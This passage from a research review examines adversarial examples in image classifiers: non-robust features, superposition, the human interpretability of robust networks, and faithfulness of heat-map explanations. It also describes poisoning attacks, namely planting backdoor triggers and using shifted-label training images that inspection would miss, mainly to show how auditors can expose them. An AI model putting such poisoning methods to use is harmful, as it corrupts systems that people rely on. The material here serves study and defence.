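| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran also created a task that has no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, failed on nearly all test images after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

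Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. On their account, removing the faults in a network will not remove every adversarial example. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not fool other networks, and that other networks learn nothing from them, as their theory predicts.

They also argued that networks trained on the shifted-label data rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. The networks did so in the original experiment, by 43.7% to 16.2%, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ replication with PGD they relied more on robust features, by 40.4% to 23.7%. So these experiments show that useful non-robust features exist, but not what share of an ordinary network's decisions depends on them.

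### Mislabelled images without perturbations

A network can also learn from wrong labels when nobody has altered the images. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network for two epochs, labelled the CIFAR-10 training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mistakes was 49.7% accurate on the test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothes, and a new network trained on these labels classified 91% of digits correctly. Wallace sees both as distillation, in which one network learns what another has learned by training on its predictions.

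Engstrom and colleagues accepted the description but not the objection. Passing on a network's features can produce an accurate new network only if those features work on real data. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. The green background is a useful clue, even though it gives the wrong answer here. The labels in Nakkiran's data also matched the first network's answers, but a new network could not learn to classify real photographs from that data.

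But anyone can see the green background, so Wallace's experiments show that success with wrong labels alone does not prove that a network has learned something invisible. The shifted-label experiment is better evidence because everything people can see in its images points to the wrong class.

Nakkiran noted a practical consequence. If someone perturbs the training images in the same way but keeps the correct labels, the trained network will give shifted labels to ordinary photographs 43.7% of the time, according to the original figures, calling cats birds and dogs deer. A person who inspected the training images and labels would find nothing wrong with them.

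### A definition that covers too much

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes some that nobody would want to count. Suppose a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.90 is added to independent pure noise that an attacker can lower by 2, and the sum is divided by √2 to restore its variance to 1. The result has a usefulness of 0.64, which falls to about −0.78 under attack. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its information comes from the robust feature and an attacker can exploit only the noise.

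Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition permits Goh's mixtures but reply that their experiment rules them out as an explanation. An attack on a mixture would change only the noise, so a network trained on the shifted labels would associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail the test. The evidence for useful non-robust features therefore comes from the experiment rather than the definition, and Goh calls finding a better definition an open problem.

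Goh also looked for non-robust features in a linear classifier that separates trucks from frogs. None of the basic patterns in the data was both useful and easy to reverse, but adding up many faint ones produced a feature that was both. If deep networks work similarly, a non-robust feature may be a sum of many small clues rather than a single identifiable pattern.

### Other ways of learning

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They used three methods that need no labels to train networks on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's representation. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove noise. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's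 representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images.

On CIFAR-10, the worst of these ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for images rebuilt from a robust network. Non-robust features had worked much better in supervised learning, which uses labels. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

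Similarly, adversarial examples made against a supervised ResNet misled other supervised networks with different architectures, but they rarely misled a ResNet trained by contrastive learning.

These results are evidence against the idea that the patterns are generally useful facts about photographs, but the design may exaggerate the difference. The rebuilt images mostly look like their random starting images, and the signal that matches the label is faint. Training a network to fill in patches does little to make it preserve such a signal, even one that predicts the label well. The linear classifier then cannot use the signal, and the visible content doesn't help because it does not match the labels.

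The finding also matters less for explaining a particular classifier. If a supervised network uses a shortcut, a faithful explanation has to include it, whether or not other kinds of network use it.

### From invisible patterns to unreadable explanations

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that if a network relies on patterns people cannot recognise, no explanation of it can be both faithful and fully readable, because a faithful explanation must include those patterns. Visualisation methods that favour natural-looking pictures would hide features the network uses. Explanations that are both readable and faithful would then require a change in how the network is trained, with robustness as a constraint on what it may learn.

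They illustrate the constraint with two classes that follow Gaussian distributions. Suppose each input has two coordinates, which average 1 and 0.1 in class +1 and −1 and −0.1 in class −1. In both classes, the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, so the coordinates predict the label equally well. The most accurate linear classifier divides each class +1 average by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. An attacker can exploit the large second weight, because a change of 0.2 moves the second coordinate from one class's average to the other's.

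For small budgets, robust training keeps the averages but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4),

where c tends to grow with the budget. With c = 0.1, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The classifier now relies far less on the second coordinate, and its gradient also points more nearly from one class average to the other.

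The argument about explanations assumes that ordinary networks use non-robust features. The shifted-label experiment supports this, and Engstrom and colleagues welcomed separate evidence that networks can learn from fine, high-frequency detail alone. But if non-robust features contribute little to a particular decision, leaving them out of the explanation does little harm.

The next claim, that people cannot understand these features, is less certain. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. Choosing from a list of labels is much easier than explaining a pattern, but the result suggests that people can make some sense of some adversarial images. People can also understand things they cannot see, as astronomers do with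 radio signals, and researchers can enlarge a faint pattern, measure it or describe it in words.

An explanation also doesn't have to be either misleading or unreadable. It could attribute 70% of a score to a visible shape and the other 30% to an unidentified fine texture. This would be incomplete but not false, and the reader would know how much remains unexplained.

Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion about training assumes that robustness removes the unreadable features and keeps the readable ones. Some evidence suggests that it tends to. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reports that adversarial training removed exactly the features built to be non-robust in a toy model. Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by matching a network's activations, provides further evidence. It fails with ordinary ResNets but works with adversarially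 trained ones. Engstrom and colleagues found that it also works with the older networks VGG and AlexNet, whose early layers are almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. Within each network, the more robust layers gave better pictures.

In their 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues write that robust networks seem closer to human intuition, but they still treat this as unconfirmed, adding "if this property were to be confirmed".

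### Faint patterns and meaningless patterns

The definition of a non-robust feature depends on which changes an attacker may make and does not involve people. In the Gaussian example, robust training reduces the weight on the second coordinate only because that coordinate's values are small. Multiplying the coordinate by ten would make it as robust as the first without changing what it represents.

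A feature can be meaningful even if a small perturbation can reverse it. Suppose a hairline fracture on an X-ray is five intensity steps darker than the bone around it. A radiologist would consider the fracture the most important thing in the image, but an attacker who can change every pixel by up to eight intensity steps (8/255) can erase it. Robust training at that budget would therefore discourage a network from using it.

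A pattern can also survive every allowed change to an image and still mean nothing to people. If a faulty camera added the same bright, irregular speckle to every photograph of one class, a robust network could rely on that speckle, just as it could rely on a hospital's stamp to sort X-rays. The network's gradient might show the speckle clearly, but a person would not know what it was.

For photographs of animals and vehicles, the two properties overlap considerably, since people mostly identify these by large, high-contrast shapes. They probably overlap less in medical scans, satellite images and other data where experts look for faint detail. Ilyas and colleagues call for building "human priors" into training, and a limit on pixel changes is only a rough version of such a prior.

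## Superposition as a link between robustness and interpretability

Adversarial examples may arise from how a network stores features, as well as from the non-robust features it learns. When two features share units, which is called superposition, an attacker can disturb one by changing the other. Shared units are also hard for people to interpret, so superposition might explain why ordinary networks are both easy to attack and hard to understand.

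### Storing more features than there are units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. When feature i is active with strength xᵢ, it adds xᵢWᵢ to the activations, where Wᵢ is the feature's direction. A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the layer represents more than m features, so some of their directions overlap.

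They studied this with a small model that compresses a list of n features into m hidden units and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and if a column's length is near zero, the model does not represent that feature. The n × n matrix WᵀW contains the overlaps between these directions. Its entry in row i and column j is how much feature j leaks into the output for feature i, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

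Suppose two features share one hidden unit, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8. The second output would be −0.8, but the ReLU sets it to zero, so the model recovers (0.8, 0) exactly. It also recovers (0, 0.6) exactly. When both features are active, as in (0.8, 0.6), the model wrongly returns (0.2, 0). If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, both are active on only 1% of inputs. Storing one feature and ignoring the other would cause an error on 10% of inputs.

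Superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. When every feature was always active, Elhage and colleagues' models stored only the m most important ones. As features became sparser, the models stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated arrangements.

The hidden unit in the example is positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the two features may be unrelated. In a larger model, a unit can respond to many unrelated features, so someone who sees it become active cannot tell which feature activated it.

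### Attacking the overlaps

On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference is small, and a negative bias b can remove most of it. An attacker, however, can change many features together. Suppose 25 features each overlap a target feature by 0.2, and b = −0.2. If one of the 25 is active at 0.5 on an ordinary input, it adds 0.1 to the target, which the bias cancels. If an attacker raises all 25 by 0.1, they add 25 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5, and 0.3 remains after the bias.

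The overlaps help an attacker more under an ℓ∞ threat model than under an ℓ2 one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, changing the target feature alone moves its output by 0.1, and changing the other 25 features as well moves it by 0.6. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, changing the target alone moves its output by 0.5, and the best combination of changes moves it by 0.71.

If this is how adversarial examples work, adversarial training should reduce superposition. A network could store fewer features or arrange them so that they overlap less. Each unit would then respond to fewer features and be easier to interpret. The hypothesis would also explain why robust networks lose clean accuracy, since they give up features they could otherwise use.

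### Evidence that robust networks have less superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. To change how many features the models stored, they varied how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. They then attacked the models with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input's length. Models with more features per hidden unit were generally more vulnerable.

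Next they trained new models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These stored fewer features than ordinary models trained at the same sparsity. In one pair they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis measure features per hidden unit by summing the squared entries of W. Their printed formula divides this sum by the number of features, 100, which would give at most 1 if every stored feature had a direction of length 1. Dividing by the 20 hidden units instead gives the intended measure, which can reach 5.

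The link between superposition and vulnerability is partly built into the toy model, whose output depends on the input only through WᵀW and the bias. If 100 feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, WᵀW can multiply the size of a change in the input by up to 100/20 = 5, ignoring the ReLU and the bias. Without overlaps between directions, that factor is at most 1. The number of features per unit therefore almost determines how vulnerable such a model can be. An image classifier has many layers and could be vulnerable for other reasons.

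Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis estimated its superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on one ordinary ResNet18 and on three that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Each autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 dictionary features at a time. At every setting, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with lower error.

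They interpret this as less superposition, because a network with more overlapping features should be harder to reconstruct, and they could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training could also lower the error just by making fewer features active at once. Suppose two networks give every feature its own unit, so neither has any superposition, but one has eight active features per image and the other has 30. An autoencoder limited to eight features per image can reconstruct the first network's activations exactly but not the second's.

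Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features were active under attack. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits their expectation that an attack disturbs many features at once. FGSM, a one-step attack, raised it only to 128, although one step is usually enough to fool an ordinary network. Autoencoders may also use extra features to reconstruct any activations unlike their training data, so the PGD result is weak evidence for interference.

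### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. They ran an autoencoder on many inputs and computed each dictionary feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. From these shares they calculated an effective number of features, F, and divided it by the number of units N:

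F = e^H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and ψ = F/N.

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the rarer features count for less. In a layer with two units, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than units, which is how Bereska and colleagues define superposition. On 100 toy models with known features, ψ correlated at 0.94 with the value computed directly from the weights.

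They then trained networks with PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Adversarial training sometimes reduced the number of effective features and sometimes increased it. On the two simpler datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the number rose by up to 100% in two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. Single-layer networks with eight units lost features on every MNIST task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

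Adversarial training cut the number of effective features in the early layers of a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by up to half and increased it in the late layers up to fourfold. The increase in the late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes features when the task is hard for the network's capacity and adds them when the network has capacity to spare. If so, fewer features cannot be the general reason robust networks look more readable.

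This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis. A ResNet-18 might have too little capacity for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but plenty for CIFAR-10's ten.

The fourfold increase is also not necessarily an increase in superposition. The autoencoders' dictionaries had four times as many features as the layer had units, so F could not exceed 4N. If F quadrupled, it was at most N before adversarial training, so those late layers had no superposition in the ordinary network by Bereska and colleagues' definition. Yet ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are very easy to attack. This counts against superposition in the late layers as the cause of this vulnerability, although the early layers, which lost features, could still be responsible.

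The number of effective features, F, also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. The autoencoder's loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation of the dictionary features. If a layer's activations grow tenfold, the squared error grows 100-fold but the penalty only tenfold. The autoencoder may then use more features even though the overlaps in the network have not changed. Researchers therefore need to rescale the activations before comparing networks, as Gorton and Lewis did. With a weak penalty, F can also keep growing as the dictionary grows. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks measured in the same way.

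### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) avoids autoencoders by studying a classifier's last layer. The features in that layer are the classes, and each class c has a known direction w_c in the weights. The score for class c is w_c·h, where h is the vector of activations the layer receives.

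They first built toy classifiers that compress evidence for many classes into a few hidden units. The best attack for turning class A into class B under an ℓ2 budget changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and w_B − w_A. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random directions.

The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Let w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0, 1), so that w_B − w_A = (−1, 1). If a third class has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with this difference is zero, and the attack does not change the evidence for that class. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, and the attack reduces the evidence for it. Both models store three classes in two units, so only the arrangement differs. This may help explain why Gorton and Lewis's robust models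 were often more robust than their number of features would suggest.

Storing more classes in the same number of units made the toy classifiers much less robust. With two hidden units, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five units, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for 20. The 20-class classifier was more robust than the eight-class one, so the number of classes alone does not explain the decline.

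On the superposition account, a feature can be robust in one network and vulnerable in another, depending on which other directions it overlaps. Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a robust feature does not depend on how a network stores it. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could learn fragile patterns and also store them in overlapping directions.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. The table gives accuracy against PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

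| Units in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two units and 0.16 with ten. Superposition in the last layer therefore affects which perturbations succeed.

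Widening the transformer's last layer from two units to ten had little effect on how many attacks succeed, even though a layer with ten units for ten classes needs no superposition. Of the images that the wider transformer classified correctly without an attack, it still classified only 15% correctly under PGD, compared with 20% for the transformer with two units. Stevinson and colleagues use the accuracy figures to argue that low capacity does not cause these networks' vulnerability. The same figures show that removing most of the overlap in the last layer does not make the networks robust, though overlaps in earlier layers might still matter. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and that networks can be vulnerable without it.

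### Which features disappear

To explain why adversarial training reduces superposition in Gorton and Lewis's toy model, Elimadi proposes that the model discards non-robust features and so has fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. A feature counted as discarded if its column in the weight matrix W was shorter than 0.01.

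At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 features labelled non-robust. At two of those levels, the ordinary model dropped none, so the difference came from adversarial training.

But the choice of amplitudes largely determines which features the model will drop. The attacker's ℓ2 budget is 10% of the average input's length, or about 0.9 to 1.4 for these data. A small feature never exceeds 0.2, and the active small features in an input typically have a combined length of only 0.5 to 0.7. The attacker can therefore erase all of them without using the full budget. Omitting a small feature also adds a squared error of at most 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a large one.

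The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove features that are much smaller than the perturbation budget. Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features also predict a label, but this model reconstructs its input and has no labels. A more informative test would fix the budget and vary feature amplitudes between 0.2 and 6, or use features of equal size that differ in how well they predict a label.

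In another of Elimadi's experiments, all 100 features had the same distribution, yet the adversarially trained model dropped more of them than the ordinary one. No feature was less robust than any other before training, so non-robustness cannot explain which ones the model dropped. A simpler explanation is that overlaps between features do more harm under attack, so the model does better with fewer features.

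Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps with other features than the kept ones did. The printed formula cannot measure these overlaps because it uses WWᵀ, which compares hidden units. W has 20 rows, one per hidden unit, and 100 columns, one per feature, so the overlaps between features are in the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW. The accompanying text describes a total for each column of W, so the formula is probably a misprint.

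Even with the right matrix, the comparison would reveal little, because Elimadi first rescales the columns to the same length. Two dropped features with columns of length 0.005 that point the same way have an overlap of 0.000025, which rescaling turns into 1, even though the model barely represents either feature and so they hardly interfere with anything. The number of dropped features depends only on the original column lengths, so rescaling does not affect it.

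### Deciding between the measures

These studies measure different things under the name of superposition, and each measure can change for other reasons.

| Measure | Effect of adversarial training | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Features per hidden unit in toy models (Gorton and Lewis; Elimadi) | Falls | Lengthening or shortening the columns of W |
| Autoencoder error on ImageNet (Gorton and Lewis) | Falls | The number of features active at once |
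| Effective features per unit, ψ (Bereska and colleagues) | Falls or rises | The scale of the activations, the dictionary size and the penalty |
| Overlap between class directions (Stevinson and colleagues) | Not tested | The number of classes |

Researchers could test whether the two autoencoder measures agree by applying both to the same networks. They would train ResNet-18s on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with and without adversarial training, rescale the activations and use identical autoencoders throughout. If Bereska and colleagues are right about capacity, adversarial training should increase ψ in the networks trained on 10 classes and reduce it in those trained on 1,000. If reconstruction error fell in the same layers where ψ rose, at least one of the measures would not be tracking superposition.

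Testing whether superposition causes vulnerability requires changing the amount of superposition without adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis did this in toy models but could not do so in an image classifier. Bereska and colleagues suggest using an architecture that discourages superposition and then measuring its robustness. For a fair comparison, the modified network would need the same clean accuracy as an ordinary one, and evaluators would need to test both with a strong attack such as AutoAttack.

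They would also need a third network, trained with a penalty on the length of its gradients but with its overlaps unchanged. Discouraging superposition might make a network less sensitive to every kind of change, as a gradient penalty does. If the network with fewer overlaps were more robust than the third network, and their gradients were equally short, the overlaps themselves would be a likely cause of vulnerability. If the two were equally robust, lower sensitivity would be enough to explain the improvement.

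## Whether robustness makes models easier to understand or audit

A network can have recognisable gradients without being transparent. The classifier that associated horses with blue sky produced pictures that people could interpret, but it had learned the wrong thing. An auditor needs explanations that correctly identify what a model uses, and a reliable way to find its faults. The case for robustness as an aid to transparency rests on three claims. The one with the most evidence is that robust models treat images more as people do. The other two are that explanations of robust models are more faithful and that people find these models' faults more easily.

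### What people see

Engstrom and colleagues judged for themselves whether images with matching representations looked alike. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, had other people judge. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations as a particular photograph at some stage of a network. Every later stage then matches too, so the network gives both images the same label. Feather and colleagues made metamers with the same kind of search as Engstrom and colleagues, always starting from random noise. If people can't tell what a metamer shows, the network ignores differences between it and the photograph that matter to people.

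Participants sorted metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%. They did little better than that on metamers from the late stages of ordinary networks. In two experiments with 20 participants each, one on ResNet50 and one on AlexNet, adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in every version tested. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. Late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

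Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, though with so few networks the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6. Stronger evidence comes from two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust. One filters out fine detail before shrinking its activations, and the other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. The first had much more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

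They also found that people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made to match several networks at once are more recognisable, which fits this explanation.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether robust networks can predict which small changes to an image alter what people see. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Bartoldson and colleagues' later study of how people label attacked images had only three participants.

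The perturbations had an ℓ2 budget of 30, enough to change every intensity in a 224 × 224 colour image by about 20/255. Random changes of this size barely affect people's answers, and changes guided by an ordinary ResNet-50 also had little effect. When the changes were guided by an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When these changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect.

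The match with people was incomplete. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of a second robust network. A training budget of 3 worked best. Networks trained with a budget of 1 predicted people's errors less well, and those trained with a budget of 10 needed larger perturbations to produce the same effect on people.

These large effects show that adversarial training teaches a network a good deal about how people tell animals apart. But participants only named what they saw. They were not asked to predict the network's behavior or identify which part of the picture it had used.

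*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) came closer to testing understanding. Participants saw two photographs and had to say which one activated a particular unit more strongly, so guessing would score 50%. As a guide, they also saw example images that activated the unit strongly and weakly. These were either real photographs or synthetic images made by gradient ascent. The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine networks, with at least 63 participants per network.

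Synthetic images helped people significantly more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' claim about single units, using units that nobody had picked for their looks. But real photographs helped far more, even for the robust network. People scored about 80% with them, and most differences between networks were not significant. Robust training may therefore add little for someone who already has photographs. Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs were extreme cases. Scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones.

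### Whether explanations are more faithful

Many explanations of image classifiers are heat maps that mark the important pixels. A map is faithful if the pixels it marks are the ones the network uses. The simplest kind ranks pixels by the size of the input gradient. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested whether these rankings are faithful.

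1. Rank the pixels in every image by the size of the network's gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy, and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A random ranking would score zero on average. For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for predicting the label than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained ResNets had positive scores, which rose with the perturbation budget used in training.

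This test measures which pixels help a new network, and the original network may have used others. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they could tell which part of the image a network used. Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, one above the other in random order. Networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers, so they were using only the digit. The gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

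When the digit was always at the top, ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. Shah and colleagues infer that an ordinary network's gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They call this feature leakage.

A simplified task shows how robustness can prevent this. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and all the others are zero. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers labels every input correctly, but its gradient is the same for all five positions, so it doesn't reveal which one held the label. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.35 can also change the classifier's answer, because a score of 1 can fall to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75.

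A network can resist this attack by ignoring any number between −0.35 and 0.35, much as Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier erased small changes. The number that holds the label is still at least 0.65 in size after the attack, so the network uses it, and the gradient at the other positions is zero. Shah and colleagues found the same contrast in networks they trained on this task. The ordinary network's gradient weighted all five positions equally, while the robust network's gradient picked out the position that held the label. They leave open how adversarial training prevents leakage in larger networks.

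This advantage seems limited to maps made from input gradients. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared nine kinds of heat map on 12 ImageNet networks. They checked whether each map's most important pixel lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object, and how well a box based on the map overlapped the human one. Robust networks did significantly better than ordinary ones with the three gradient methods. They did no better with methods that use the last convolutional layer's activations, such as GradCAM, or with methods that cover parts of the image and record how the output changes, such as RISE.

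GradCAM and RISE were also among the best methods overall. An auditor could therefore use GradCAM on an ordinary network instead of retraining it, and avoid losing about 20 points of accuracy on ImageNet.

However, a faithful map doesn't always find the object. A faithful map of the horse classifier would mark the sky and fail this test. Two other scores depend on the network's output. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and averages the probability of the predicted class as they are removed, so a low score is good. Insertion adds the pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a high score is good. Robust networks scored better on deletion, and ordinary networks scored better on insertion.

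Nourelahi and colleagues trace this contradiction to confidence, which averaged 0.56 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.89 for the ordinary one. Suppose both probabilities fall linearly to zero as pixels disappear. The deletion scores are then 0.28 and 0.45, so the robust network ranks higher even if its map is no better. If the probabilities rise in the same way during insertion, the scores are again 0.28 and 0.45, but the ordinary network ranks higher. Neither score fairly compares networks whose confidence differs this much.

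Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that small changes to an input can also alter the explanations most interpretability methods produce. An auditor would want to know that an explanation stays roughly the same under such changes, but high robust accuracy guarantees only that the label stays the same.

### Finding hidden triggers

To plant a backdoor in a network, someone adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a chosen label. The trained network works normally on images without the trigger but outputs the chosen label when the trigger is present, so test accuracy on clean images won't reveal the backdoor.

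In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) used robustness to expose backdoors. An image that carries the trigger is a kind of adversarial example, but attacks on an ordinary poisoned network usually find meaningless noise before the trigger. They therefore put a denoiser in front of the network and applied randomized smoothing, which made it robust without retraining. They then attacked the smoothed network with large ℓ2 budgets of 20 or 60 and examined the results.

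In one demonstration, the networks distinguished pandas from aeroplanes, and a trigger of 30 × 30 pixels made them output "aeroplane". Adversarial examples made from panda pictures contained dense patches of colour, usually similar to the trigger's colours. Such patches were much less common with a clean network. Sun and colleagues cropped the patches, or copied their colours, and pasted them onto other images. These new triggers often worked as well as the original or better, while the same procedure failed on clean networks.

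They also report a user study in which the method helped people identify poisoned networks substantially more than standard explanation methods or ordinary adversarial examples did. Of the experiments on robustness and interpretability described here, this one comes closest to a real audit. It also suggests that robustness can be useful temporarily, since the auditor smooths a network only to inspect it and the developer can keep using the original.

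The method looks for triggers that are patches, so it doesn't directly apply to triggers that warp the whole image or blend another picture into it. When the trigger was random noise, the coloured regions no longer matched it. A denoiser might also erase a very faint trigger before it reaches the network. Sun and colleagues chose the suspicious patches by eye in their main experiments, and they had more practice than most auditors would have.

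### Relying on misleading cues

Some faults come from the training data without anyone planting them. A spurious feature, such as the hospital's stamp on an X-ray, predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. Adversarial training can make a model rely more on such features.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget increases reliance on spurious features in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. With an ℓ∞ budget, this happens only when the spurious features have a larger scale than the real ones.

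To see why, suppose the real feature equals the target y exactly, and the spurious feature equals y plus some noise. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 1 and 0, because the spurious feature adds no further information about y. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would let half the noise into the prediction, but they may also reduce the damage an attacker can do. The table shows how far an attacker with budget ε can move the prediction at most.

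| Attacker's budget | Weights 1 and 0 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | 0.5ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

If the noise is small compared with ε, spreading the weight across features helps under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget but not under an ℓ∞ budget. But if the spurious feature were 2y plus noise, a weight of 0.5 on it alone would predict y and halve the effect of an ℓ∞ attack, which would favor relying on that feature.

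*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports more favourable results. When a spurious feature is correlated with the label but doesn't dominate the data, ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on it under a broad range of conditions. They can help even when the correlation is extreme, if the real features are easy to learn.

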